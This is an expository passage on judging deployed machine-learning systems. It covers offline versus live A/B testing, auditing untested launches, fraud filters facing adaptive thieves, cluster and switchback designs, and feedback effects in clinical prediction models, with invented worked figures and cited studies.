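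Results from Nubank, a digital bank, are more encouraging. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 versions of a chatbot that answers questions about card deliveries. Language models checked each version for failures offline, and customers rated how likely they were to recommend the service after a real conversation. The two best versions cut the offline failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points compared with the first version, and raised the satisfaction score by 37 points. Another version barely improved on either measure.

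The evidence does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that offline gains reliably predict live ones and reduce the need for live experiments. The 11 changes aren't independent, because later versions built on earlier ones. The first version could only search help pages and pass customers on to a human, which left a lot of room for improvement.

The team also used the offline scores to exclude unpromising versions, so nobody knows how much customers would have liked them. Such screening can distort the estimates. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a team records only changes that scored above average offline, and the corrected R² is 1 when the true value is 0.6.

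The results for the bank's other chatbots are another reason not to pool different kinds of change. For a chatbot about overdue debts, offline failures fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40. For one about credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by about 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. A ratio of satisfaction gains to offline gains calculated from one of these chatbots would be badly wrong for the other.

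### What happens when a team stops testing its winners

If a team adopts the rule and it works, the team will then run A/B tests only on changes with middling offline scores. It will never learn the live effects of the changes it ships without a test, which are the ones the rule is supposed to make safe. This is the same selective labels problem that occurs with payments.

The relationship between offline gains and live outcomes can break without anyone noticing. Engineers who know that a gain of 2.94 points gets their change shipped will look for ways to gain 2.94 points, and some of these will raise the judge's score without helping customers. Schultzberg simulated a break in which true offline gains beyond 2 points worsen the live outcome. The share of shipped changes that were harmful rose to 31%, although the shipping rule was meant to keep it to at most 10%. The team still ran A/B tests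 on the middling changes, but a monitor on those results detected the break in only 1.7% of simulations.

As with random release at the payment company, the team can pick a random share of the changes it would have shipped untested and run an A/B test on them. These *audits* need not delay launches, because the team can ship each change to most users and keep a small group on the old version. If the team also worries about rejecting good changes, it can audit some of the rejected ones.

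When the simulated team audited 40% of shipped changes, it noticed the break 96% of the time, typically within three or four rounds of launches. Harmful launches after the break fell from 59 per simulation to 23. The team shipped only about 19 of 150 changes per round without a test, so it had to audit about eight. A lower rate also works but takes longer to reveal a problem.

### Launching without a live test

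Speed is the obvious argument for launching on offline evidence. Schultzberg notes in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* that an offline test takes hours, while an A/B test often takes days or weeks. Automated research is also producing candidates faster than anyone can test them on users. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) reports 636 completed experiments with changed recommendation models in about 25 days, of which 560 beat their baseline offline. Many of the experiments built on models that had already beaten their baselines, so this isn't a success rate. A team that can test only a few dozen of these candidates live already relies on offline scores to decide which ones users never see, and it is better to do so under an explicit rule with a stated risk.

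The case for deployment simulation is even stronger for rare harms. Suppose an old chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10 of every 100,000 replies and a new one does so in 15. A live test would need nearly 800,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and users would receive about 120 dangerous replies from the new one. Deployment simulation can provide an estimate before anyone gets hurt. A forecast that is off by a factor of 1.5 may miss a difference this small, but it will often reveal a tenfold increase, which is a good reason to delay a launch.

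The main objection is that offline tests leave out some outcomes. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with a shipped improvement. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to protect secondary measures, such as crash rates and listening time, from problems that no offline test had flagged. Schultzberg's rule limits risk for only one chosen outcome, so a change can pass it and still make the app crash.

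A good record of offline forecasts can suggest that a change will probably help, but a company still needs live tests to measure how much it helps and whether one goal suffers for another. In *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026), offline gains from a delivery app's earlier shop-ranking models had consistently turned into live wins, but the researchers still ran three A/B tests on the new model. Its first version raised first-time orders from a shop by 5.5% and overall conversion by 0.16%.

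On balance, launching on offline evidence suits teams that make many small changes of one kind, can undo them quickly, and serve people who gain nothing by evading the system. Editing a support chatbot's instructions is an example, provided the team keeps auditing. Offline evidence also works well for measures that the system itself controls. In *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026), replaying old traffic predicted almost exactly how often a new rule would fetch shopping suggestions, because the rule makes that decision. The team still used live experiments for final validation.

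Live tests are necessary when a company replaces a design with a different one, when a mistake is hard to undo, or when opponents will adapt. The payment company meets all three conditions. It may replace its filter every two years, so after a decade it would have five pairs of forecasts and results, far too few to estimate Schultzberg's relationship between them. Even 200 pairs could be misleading if each live test ended before the thieves reacted.

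## Running live trials that reveal feedback and adaptation

Most engineers would start the payment company's live test small, to limit the damage if the candidate turns out to be broken. They would use the candidate on a random 1% of payments and the incumbent on the rest, then compare the two groups after a month. But a test this small can miss how thieves adapt, as the shadow run did, because thieves who meet a new filter on one payment in a hundred have hardly any reason to study it.

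### What a 1% test measures

In the invented example, full adaptation by thieves costs either filter 11 points. Suppose thieves can't tell which filter is judging a payment, and adapt to each in proportion to how often they meet it. If the candidate's traffic share is m, then the catch rates, in percentage points, are:

- candidate: 92 − 11m
- incumbent: 91 − 11(1 − m) = 80 + 11m
- difference between the groups: 12 − 22m

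| Candidate's traffic share | Candidate catches | Incumbent catches | Difference | Whole company catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.9% | 80.1% | 11.8 points | 80.2% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 81.1% | 9.8 points | 82.1% |
| 50% | 86.5% | 85.5% | 1 point | 86.0% |
| 100% | 81% | – | – | 81% |

The 1% test gives almost the same result as the shadow run. The company then replaces the incumbent entirely, expecting to gain about 12 points, but gains only 1.

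In the last column, the company catches 86% of frauds when half the payments go to each filter, which is more than either filter catches alone once thieves have adapted to it. In this model the company should keep both filters running permanently because that splits the thieves' effort, but real thieves might find one trick that beats both.

### Why the group difference is not the launch effect

The two groups in the test face the same thieves, and what the thieves learn from one filter changes their success against the other. This is called interference, which the usual analysis of an A/B test assumes does not occur.

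The difference between the groups compares two filters facing the same population of thieves. The launch effect compares the candidate deciding everything, once thieves have adapted to it (81%), to the incumbent deciding everything, once thieves have adapted to that (80%). These two situations never exist at the same time. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) gives the equivalent for an online marketplace, the *global treatment effect*, which is total sales if the whole market gets a change minus total sales if nobody does.

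Fitting a line to the differences measured at several shares and extending it to 100% doesn't give the launch effect either. The line 12 − 22m gives −10 at that point, which is the gap between 81% and 91%, the rates the two filters would reach against thieves who had all adapted to the candidate. A manager who mistook this for the launch effect would bring the old filter back, and the company would be 1 point worse off after the thieves had readjusted.

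Extending each group's line separately works better. The candidate's line reaches 81% at a share of 100% and the incumbent's reaches 80% at a share of 0%, which gives the correct difference of 1 percentage point.

The 50% test also gives 1 point, but only because adaptation hurts both filters equally. Suppose the candidate lost 15 points to full adaptation instead of 11, so launching it would leave the company 3 points worse off. The difference between the groups would be 12 − 26m. A 50% test would show a loss of 1 point, which has the right sign but is too small. A 1% test would show a gain of 11.7 points, compared with 11.8 before. A 1% test could not realistically collect enough data to distinguish a candidate that helps slightly from one that does harm.

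This result depends on thieves being unable to tell the filters apart. The sellers of Instagram followers described earlier reacted even when the platform blocked activity in only a tenth of accounts. If thieves can work out which cards the candidate filter screens, and find it worth the effort, they will adapt to each filter separately, and even a small test will eventually show the 1-point difference.

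Interference can occur without an adversary. Suppose a booking site serves a town with 100 hotel rooms that fill up every night. Half the visitors see a more persuasive page and book 60 rooms, leaving 40 for the other half. The test shows a 50% increase in bookings, but a full launch would add none because the town has no more rooms. Shared data can instead hide an effect. If two music recommenders learn from the same pool of clicks, songs that the candidate promotes will also climb in the incumbent's lists, and the two groups will look more alike than they would if each recommender were launched separately.

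### Groups that do not interact

The most direct remedy is to divide the deployment into groups that don't affect each other, called *clusters*, and randomly assign a system to each. The evaluator compares the average outcome in clusters that got the candidate with the average in those that didn't. The difference estimates the launch effect, as long as clusters have little influence on each other.

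Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured how much difference this makes when Airbnb raises its booking fees. If only some homes in a city become more expensive, a guest put off by the price of one can book a cheaper one nearby. The homes with the higher fee then lose a booking and the others gain one, so the increase looks more harmful than it would be if it applied to every home.

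They used records of which homes people viewed in the same search session to group listings into clusters of up to 1,000. From 16 to 21 March 2019, they ran two experiments at once on 2,602,782 listings. In a random quarter of the clusters, they randomly assigned the higher fee to individual listings. In the other three quarters, all the listings in a cluster got the same fee.

The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when it was assigned to individual listings, and by 0.277 when it was assigned to whole clusters. Interference therefore accounted for 19.76% of the individual-listing estimate, give or take about 9 percentage points. This is a lower limit, because guests still compare homes in different clusters. The bias seemed larger in places with plenty of empty homes (29%) than in places with strong demand (12%), though that difference could be due to chance. One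 would expect such a difference, because guests have few other homes to switch to where every home eventually gets booked.

The clustered design is less precise for a given number of listings. The clustered experiment needed 1,955,405 listings to reach a standard error of 0.012, while the other experiment reached 0.013 with 647,377. Those figures suggest that a listing in the clustered experiment supplied only about 40% as much information as one in the other.

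Knowing how interference spreads helps in choosing clusters. Holtz and colleagues checked whether hosts were copying each other and found that only 21.3% had looked at at least one listing page in their own area over a month. Interference was more likely to spread through guests choosing between homes, so it made sense to cluster homes that guests view together.

For fraud, the clusters would have to separate gangs of thieves from one another. Suppose the company operates in 12 countries and gives the candidate all the payments in six of them. If catch rates in different countries drift apart for reasons unrelated to the candidate, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the comparison is 3 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or 1.7 points. More payments per country won't reduce that error. The company could detect a 12-point gain, but not a 1-point gain.

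Leaks between clusters can usually be seen in the data. If attempted fraud jumps in the incumbent's countries just after the candidate starts in neighboring ones, thieves are probably moving across the border. If the incumbent's catch rate rises at the same time, gangs in different countries may be sharing advice about the new filter and putting less effort into evading the old one.

### Alternating time blocks

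Sometimes there is only one group. Drivers and passengers in a city all compete with one another, so a ride-hailing company can't cleanly test two pricing rules there side by side. It can instead run a *switchback* experiment, which switches the whole city between the two rules, choosing at random which one applies in each period.

In a switchback experiment, everyone faces the same rule at any one moment, so groups can't interfere with each other, but one period can still affect the next. For example, a price surge at noon brings in drivers who are still around at one o'clock. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) assume that this *carryover* lasts for a limited number of periods, and aim to estimate the effect of using one rule permanently instead of the other. They cite evidence that the effect of surge pricing typically fades within one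 or two hours.

A simple estimator uses only the hours that are free of carryover. If effects last two hours, the evaluator keeps an hour only if the same rule was also in force for the two hours before it, then subtracts the old rule's average from the new rule's. The two-week trial that Bojinov and colleagues use as an illustration has 336 hours. If the company tosses a coin every hour to choose the rule, only a quarter of them, about 84, qualify. If it tosses a coin every three hours, two thirds qualify, but the number of separate tosses drops to 112. Much of the work in designing a switchback is balancing the number of usable hours against the number of tosses.

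Ignoring carryover can make a switchback experiment much less accurate. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) studies effects that fade gradually, and proves that the error of a standard switchback then can't shrink faster than 1/∛T, where T is the number of periods. Halving the error takes eight times as long, compared with four times for an ordinary average. In the paper's simulations, discarding the data from a *burn-in* period after each switch reduces the error considerably.

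For the payment company, suppose again that full adaptation costs the candidate 15 points, so the launch effect is −3. Suppose also that thieves' memory of the previous filter halves every week. If the company alternates the filters regularly, it will measure:

| Block length | Weeks dropped after each switch | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0 | −1.1 points |
| 4 weeks | 0 | −1.7 points |
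| 8 weeks | 0 | −2.3 points |
| 8 weeks | 5 | −2.9 points |

If both filters lost the same 11 points, the carryover errors would happen to cancel. The estimate in the last row is nearly right, but a year contains only six full eight-week blocks, three for each filter. If the estimate keeps changing as the blocks get longer, as it does here, carryover is still present. A regular timetable is also risky because a thief who notices it can save his best attempts for the incumbent's weeks. Random switching makes this harder but produces more uneven data.

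Switchbacks therefore work best for systems whose effects pass quickly. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) adds that a switchback has to run long enough to collect a large enough sample, but relies on the market hardly changing during that time. Holtz and colleagues consider the design awkward for Airbnb, where a guest may return to the site several times over days or weeks before booking.

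Other tests can also interfere. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) treats simultaneous experiments as a separate source of error and uses the results of earlier experiments to choose a switching schedule. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) spreads the switching over many units as well as over time. Its design had the lowest standard error of the comparable designs in simulations on e-commerce data, and the results of two live experiments largely matched the simulations.

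### Several traffic shares in turn

Companies that roll out a change gradually already have some of the data they need to detect interference. Without interference, the difference between the groups should stay about the same as the candidate's share grows. Han, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, built a formal test on this idea at LinkedIn, which gives a new feature to 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of users before it measures the effect at 50%.

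One such feature gave advertisers better information for choosing which members see their ads. When only a small share of members had the feature, they were easier to target, so they saw more ads than the others. The gap narrowed as more members got the feature, because advertisers' total budget stayed about the same. A team that had stopped at 1% of members would have reported a large increase in ads shown, most of which had shifted from other members.

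The simplest form of the test works as follows:

1. Find the units that had the new version at both of two stages, and pair each with one that had the old version at both.
2. At each stage, calculate the average difference in outcome within the pairs.
3. Take the change in that average from one stage to the next, ignoring its sign.
4. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap its results from the two stages, then calculate the change again. Repeat this many times.
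5. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffled changes that are at least as large as the real one.

The shuffling is fair if the treatment in one stage does not affect outcomes in the next, and if anything else that changes between stages, such as a holiday, affects both groups equally. Han and colleagues compared the 10% and 25% stages of the advertising experiment and found strong evidence of interference.

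LinkedIn uses the test to decide which experiments most need a separate platform that splits the ads marketplace in half to avoid interference. That platform runs only one experiment at a time, and teams can wait weeks for a turn, so LinkedIn ranks experiments by p-value after the 25% stage. The test doesn't estimate the launch effect.

Trials on small shares reveal little about adaptation. In the invented fraud trial, with 30 days at each stage, the difference between the groups falls by 2 points from the 1% stage to the 10% stage, with a standard error of about 3 points. From the 10% stage to the 50% stage it falls by 8.8 points, nearly seven times the standard error of 1.3. The company would therefore have to expand the trial well beyond the usual cautious first stages to see that thieves are adapting.

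It could then extend each group's line, as described above, to estimate the launch effect. The estimate uses the candidate's rates at 10% and 50% and the incumbent's rate before the trial, and its standard error is about 1.7 points. That is precise enough to reject the 12-point gain but not to distinguish a gain of 1 point from a loss of 1 point. The estimate also depends on the line staying straight between 50% and 100%, where there is no data. Thieves might ignore the candidate until it decides a third of payments and then study it seriously.

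Both of the test's assumptions are doubtful for fraud. Thieves remember what they learned in the previous stage, and they may also improve over time, which would look like an effect of the larger share. The company can separate the effects of time and share by randomly assigning countries to different shares, such as 10% and 50%, during the same period. If the difference shrinks at the same rate everywhere, time is the likelier cause, but if it shrinks more in the 50% countries, the share matters.

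### Small random changes to live predictions

A company may not know where to look for feedback in a large system, because one model's output becomes another model's input and nobody has a complete map of the connections. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) offers a method that doesn't need such a map. It adds a little random noise to today's predictions and checks whether tomorrow's predictions change in response.

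Suppose the payment company gives every shop a daily risk score, and staff check shops with high scores more carefully. More checks find more fraud, which raises the score further, even if the shop is no worse than its neighbours. A shop's scores on consecutive days would be similar even without feedback, so a correlation between them isn't evidence of it. But if the company adds 0.1 to the scores of randomly chosen shops today and those shops tend to score higher than the others tomorrow, feedback must be the cause, because the shops were chosen at random.

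If the response is proportional, the feedback is a single slope β, the amount by which tomorrow's prediction rises for each unit added today. The evaluator estimates it by regressing tomorrow's predictions on today's noise. With n predictions, the standard error is:

s / (σ√n)

σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and s is the spread in tomorrow's predictions from all other causes. Suppose s is 2, σ is 0.1 and n is 100,000. The standard error is then 0.063, which is too large to detect a slope of 0.05. If the evaluator first uses today's score to predict tomorrow's, and this reduces the unexplained spread to 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.016 and the same slope becomes detectable.

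Wager and colleagues extend this to nonlinear or discontinuous feedback, which matters because many systems change their behaviour only when a score crosses a threshold. They assume that feedback is additive, meaning that publishing a score shifts the next one by an amount that depends only on the published score.

The pilot tested the method on a classifier in use at a search engine, but with artificial feedback. It used half of about 100,000 logged cases to fit the model and added feedback to the rest over five simulated periods, following about half a dozen rules. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The rules deliberately broke the additive assumption, and the method still recovered the rough shape of the feedback. This is good evidence that the calculation works on realistic data, but not that the search engine had a feedback problem or that the method has caught one in live use.

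The method suits systems that repeatedly score the same items, such as search results, shops or patients under observation. It can run continuously with little disturbance, and so warn engineers when a change elsewhere creates a new feedback loop. If the estimate shifts noticeably when the company doubles the noise, that suggests the assumed form of feedback is wrong.

The regression only detects effects that a prediction has on the later prediction for the same item, so it would not detect adaptive thieves. They respond to how the filter treats payments in general, and shops whose scores went up by chance face the same thieves as shops whose scores went down. Even for effects on the same item, small changes to scores only measure the response to small changes.

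### How many cases and how long

A trial's precision depends on how many relevant events each group receives, and frauds are rare. With 1% of traffic, the candidate decides 100 payments a day, of which only 3 are fraudulent, so it receives 90 frauds in 30 days. The standard error of its catch rate is then √(p(1 − p)/90), which is about 3 percentage points if the true rate p is 92% and about 4 if it is 81%.

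| Traffic share | Frauds the candidate meets in 30 days | Standard error of the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 2.9 points |
| 10% | 900 | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 4,500 | 0.7 points |

These figures are optimistic because they treat every fraud as independent. If thieves send nearly identical payments in batches of ten, and a filter catches or misses each batch as a whole, 90 frauds give about as much information as nine independent ones. The standard error at 1% then rises to about 9 points.

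They also assume that the company knows how many frauds each filter caught, which would normally require randomly releasing some blocked payments. The number of successful frauds per 10,000 payments is easier to measure, because customers report these frauds in both groups. Since payments were randomly assigned, both groups should receive fraud attempts at the same rate. The incumbent's rate of successful fraud starts at 60 per 10,000 and the candidate's at 24.

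Assigning each payment separately can also exaggerate the candidate's lead. A thief whom the candidate refuses can try again, and if the candidate handles 1% of payments, his next attempt has a 99% chance of going to the incumbent. If it succeeds, the fraud counts against the incumbent. Assigning whole cards or devices to a filter helps, but a thief with many cards can still retry with a different one.

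The sample size also depends on how large an effect the company wants to detect. With two equal groups, detecting a gain from 80% to 92% with 80% probability would take only about 130 frauds in each group, which is less than one day's worth. Detecting a gain from 80% to 81% would take about 24,600 frauds in each group, or 164 days of the company's entire traffic. These figures assume that the two groups face separate thieves, which they probably don't.

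A 50% trial could gather plenty of frauds within a week, before thieves have time to react. One of the Instagram sellers took three weeks to react when the platform began blocking its likes. Before the trial starts, the evaluator should therefore set a minimum number of cases and a minimum number of weeks, and the trial should meet both. If the candidate's weekly catch rate is still falling at the end, the evaluator should extend the trial.

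If the company can't collect enough cases to detect a 1-point effect, it can still run a less demanding test, such as whether the launch effect could be worse than −3 points, and that may be enough for the decision. *When Does Interference Matter?* points out that researchers have paid far more attention to bias in these estimates than to its effect on decisions. If the new filter costs nothing extra to run, a measured gain of 11.8 points and a true gain of 1 both lead to a launch. If it costs as much to run as 2 points of fraud, the company would launch based on the measured gain but not on the true one.

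### When to stop

A manager who checks the results every few days will be tempted to stop the trial as soon as they look convincing, but stopping this way produces false alarms. If there is no real difference, testing at the 5% significance level gives about a 14% chance of at least one "significant" result over five evenly spaced looks at the data, and about 19% over ten. A *sequential test* corrects for this by using stricter thresholds. With five looks, requiring a p-value below about 1.6% each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

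*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) combines a sequential test with a rollout to increasing shares of users, starting at about 1% and usually ending with everyone. The rollout continues as long as the test finds no significant difference between users with the new feature and those without it. This works well for detecting crashes and other faults that show up in large numbers.

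Finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the candidate is as good as the incumbent when a group contains only 90 frauds. A candidate that caught 75% of frauds against the incumbent's 80% would pass a 30-day stage at a 1% share about four times in five. Before increasing the candidate's share, it is safer to require evidence that, for example, its catch rate is no more than 3 points below the incumbent's.

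When opponents adapt, the rules for stopping early should also let the company end the trial at any time for harm, but not declare success before the planned end. A bad result in the first week is a good reason to stop, since thieves who haven't yet studied the filter are unlikely to become less successful later. A good result that early is the least informative of the trial because thieves have had the least time to adapt.

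A harm limit needs a number and an automatic response. At a 10% share, the candidate's group would have about 6 successful frauds a day if the candidate were as good as the incumbent, and 30 if it caught nothing. The company could automatically return all payments to the incumbent whenever the group has 15 or more in a day. If frauds were independent, this rule would interrupt a month-long trial of a candidate as good as the incumbent about 4% of the time, and would almost certainly stop, on the first day, the trial of one that caught nothing.

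Customers may take weeks to notice a fraud. If reports arrive after 14 days, a filter that catches nothing will let through 420 frauds at a 10% share before the limit takes effect, or £42,000 at £100 each. At a 1% share, it would let through 42 frauds, or £4,200. This is the best argument for starting at 1%, even though the company learns so little about adaptation at that stage. The company also needs limits on things it can see the same day, such as the share of payments the candidate blocks, the total value it approves and the number of customers who complain that it refused them.

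## Reading performance after launch

Suppose the hypothetical payment company switches all its traffic to the new filter, and six months later the filter catches 78% of frauds, down from 92% in shadow mode. Thieves may have learned to evade it, or fraud may have become harder for any filter to spot, which engineers call *drift*. Retraining on recent data often fixes drift, but thieves will study the retrained filter too. The company can tell which happened if it kept the old filter running in shadow mode after the switch.

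### Swapping the roles

| | Old filter catches | New filter catches | New filter's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 80% (live) | 92% (shadow) | +12 points |
| Six months after launch | 88% (shadow) | 78% (live) | −10 points |

Whichever filter is silent looks better. Drift that affects both filters equally would not produce this pattern. If fraud had become 3 points harder for both to catch, the old filter would now score 77% and the new one 89%, so the new filter's lead would still be 12 points.

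The four catch rates are enough to separate the causes, given some assumptions. Let q be the old filter's catch rate before launch against thieves who have adapted to neither filter, and let d be the new filter's advantage against the same thieves. Let a be the number of points a filter loses by being live, and c the number of points by which conditions have worsened for both. Then:

- old filter, live before launch: q − a = 80
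- new filter, in shadow before launch: q + d = 92
- old filter, in shadow after launch: q − c = 88
- new filter, live after launch: q + d − a − c = 78

The new filter's lead was d + a = 12 before launch and is d − a = −10 now. Adding the two equations gives d = 1, and subtracting them gives a = 11, the same adaptation loss as in the earlier examples, so q is 91 and c is 3. Of the 14 points the new filter has lost since its shadow run, 11 come from being live and 3 from worse conditions. The old filter would now be catching 77% if the company had kept it, so the launch still raises the catch rate by 1 point.

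A month of data with random release might give each lead a standard error of about 0.7 points. The estimates of d and a would then have standard errors of about 0.5 points each. The drop in performance from being live is unmistakable, but the new filter's 1-point advantage is only two standard errors from zero.

This is a derivation from invented figures, not an established method. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse a closely related problem with risk scores that doctors act on. They prove that measured performance can fall from one version of a score to the next even when the fitting method has improved, so managers may reject a better score. They also note that it is hard to tell whether an old model's errors come from drift or from the interventions it prompted. Unlike the payment company, they don't swap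 a live model with a silent one.

### What the calculation assumes

The assumption that matters most is that adaptation costs both filters the same. Without it, there are five unknowns and only four measurements, and many different stories fit:

| New filter's advantage against unadapted thieves | Old filter's loss to adaptation | New filter's loss to adaptation | Conditions worsened by | Lasting gain from the launch |
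|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 point | 13 points | 9 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| 1 point | 11 points | 11 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 4 points | 8 points | 14 points | 0 points | −2 points |

All three rows produce exactly the catch rates the company measured. In the last row, the new filter is the best of the three against thieves who haven't adapted, but launching it was a mistake because thieves can learn it so easily.

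A third filter could show which row is right, provided the company has run it in shadow mode since before the launch and has never acted on its output. Thieves would have had no chance to study it, so any change in its score would reflect the change in conditions. If its score fell from 85% to 82%, conditions worsened by 3 points and the middle row is right. If it stayed at 85%, the last row is right and the launch has left the company 2 points worse off. The third filter must not resemble either of the others, because tricks that work against one filter will probably work against a similar one.

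The thieves must also have finished adapting, which includes dropping the tricks they used against the old filter. Halfway through, the new filter would catch 83.5% and the old one 82.5%, and the equations would put the new filter's advantage at 6.5 points instead of 1. The company should repeat the calculation every month until the advantage stops changing.

The company must also continue random release after launch. Without outcomes for blocked payments, the silent filter looks better from the first day, even if thieves never react.

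Other things can look like adaptation too. The performance lost by going live includes any loss from technical faults in the live system, which the company could detect by replaying the same payments through the shadow software. If the company chose the new filter because it had the best score of many, that score may have been partly luck, which could explain why it fell but not why the old filter's score rose.

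### When success looks like failure

In hospitals, doctors can make a model look worse by acting on its predictions, even without an adversary. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. In a shadow run, nobody acts on the flags, so 40 patients deteriorate and the model's precision is 40%. After launch, doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of the 40. The other 20 still deteriorate, so the measured precision drops to 20%, although the model flags the same patients.

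Sensitivity also falls. If another 10 patients deteriorate without a flag, the model catches 40 of 50 cases (80%) before launch and 20 of 30 (67%) afterwards. Both measures get worse because 20 patients who would have deteriorated stayed well.

If p is the precision without treatment, h the share of flags that doctors act on, and e the share of deteriorations that treatment prevents, then:

observed precision = p × (1 − h × e)

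With p at 40%, h at 100% and e at 50%, the measured precision is 20%. But a model whose precision has really dropped to 20% gives the same figure if everyone ignores its flags. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice. If they follow it closely and the model seems to be getting worse, the treatments it prompts may be working. High adherence doesn't prove this, because doctors can also follow bad advice, so the hospital has to check whether fewer patients deteriorate overall.

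Even that check can mislead if treatment changes for other reasons. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes four situations, each making a model's decline harder to detect than the one before. In the first, a new treatment comes with the model. In the last, patients without an alert also start receiving the treatment, perhaps because the standard of care has changed.

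### Retraining on altered records

Retraining on recent data, the usual response when a model seems to be getting worse, may produce a new model that wrongly rates very ill patients as safe. This can happen because the recent records include patients who looked very ill but recovered because somebody acted on the old model's warning. Liley and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination, which can make flu look so rare that vaccination seems unnecessary. They show that repeated retraining can make risk estimates swing between two values forever.

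In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the problem with the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care admissions into ten periods and trained a model on the first period to predict death. They assumed that doctors using the model in the next period had saved some of the patients it correctly flagged, so they changed those patients' records from "died" to "survived" and retrained the model. They repeated this for the later periods.

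Even when doctors saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients, one round of retraining cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. At a threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so the model raised more false alarms. Performance roughly levelled off after one or two rounds. Vaid and colleagues tried removing the affected patients from the data and, separately, marking them with an extra variable, but neither fully restored specificity.

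That effect is surprisingly large for so few saved patients, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also assumes that 1% of the patients the model correctly rates as safe die because staff pay them less attention. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model. The model flags 90 of them, and doctors save four or five. With a specificity of 0.44, the model correctly clears 396 of the other 900, and about four of them die from neglect. The retraining data then contain nearly as many added deaths as prevented ones, and the added deaths are among patients who looked healthy. To catch 90% of all deaths, the retrained model may have to flag many more healthy-looking patients.

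One model can also spoil the data for another. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues trained a model to predict death after another model had been used to warn of kidney injury. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When the warnings prevented half of the injuries that the kidney model correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. The new model's specificity was 0.54, compared with 0.63 when nobody had used the kidney model.

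ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining. A model for predicting death, built after a kidney model was in use, lost 8% to 15%. These are relative losses in simulations, and no hospital has observed them in practice. They still support the easy precaution of recording which patients' care a prediction changed. Without that record, nobody can later remove those patients from the training data or adjust for their treatment.

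### Predictions that make themselves true

A model can also do harm while its accuracy holds steady or improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer and wants to treat fewer people. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and stops treating patients with a poor forecast. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

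With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones:

| | Fast-growing, alive at six months | Slow-growing, alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Only the slow-growing group gets it | 20 | 60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more, so a committee judging the launch by the AUC would call it a success.

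How to read a change in AUC therefore depends on who got the treatment before and who gets it now. In a simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination:

| Who gets treatment after launch | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a bad forecast | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
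| Patients with a good forecast | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good forecast | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The first row covers most early-warning systems, for which a falling AUC is a good sign. But the table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that the mix of patients stays the same and that doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. It also leaves out launches that change no outcomes. A hospital whose doctors already treated some patients at their discretion can use the table as a warning about interpreting AUC, but not to test whether the launch helped patients.

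Calibration is no more reliable. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after launch only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. If 40% of the patients with a 40% forecast still deteriorate after launch, the warnings have not reduced deterioration among them. Requiring stable calibration would therefore mean rejecting every early-warning system that works.

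Retraining can make the harm worse. In a hypothetical example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers a scarce form of life support only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a 9% chance to people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get it, and they die. The next version of the model is trained on those deaths and puts their chance at 0%. Better equipment might have saved some of them, but the hospital can't find out because it no longer gives these patients life support.

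### Holding some people back

A *holdback group* is a random group of people whose care or payments the new model doesn't influence, even long after launch. It shows what happens without the model over the same period, so a holiday season or a change in the standard of care affects both the holdback group and the people whose care or payments the model does influence.

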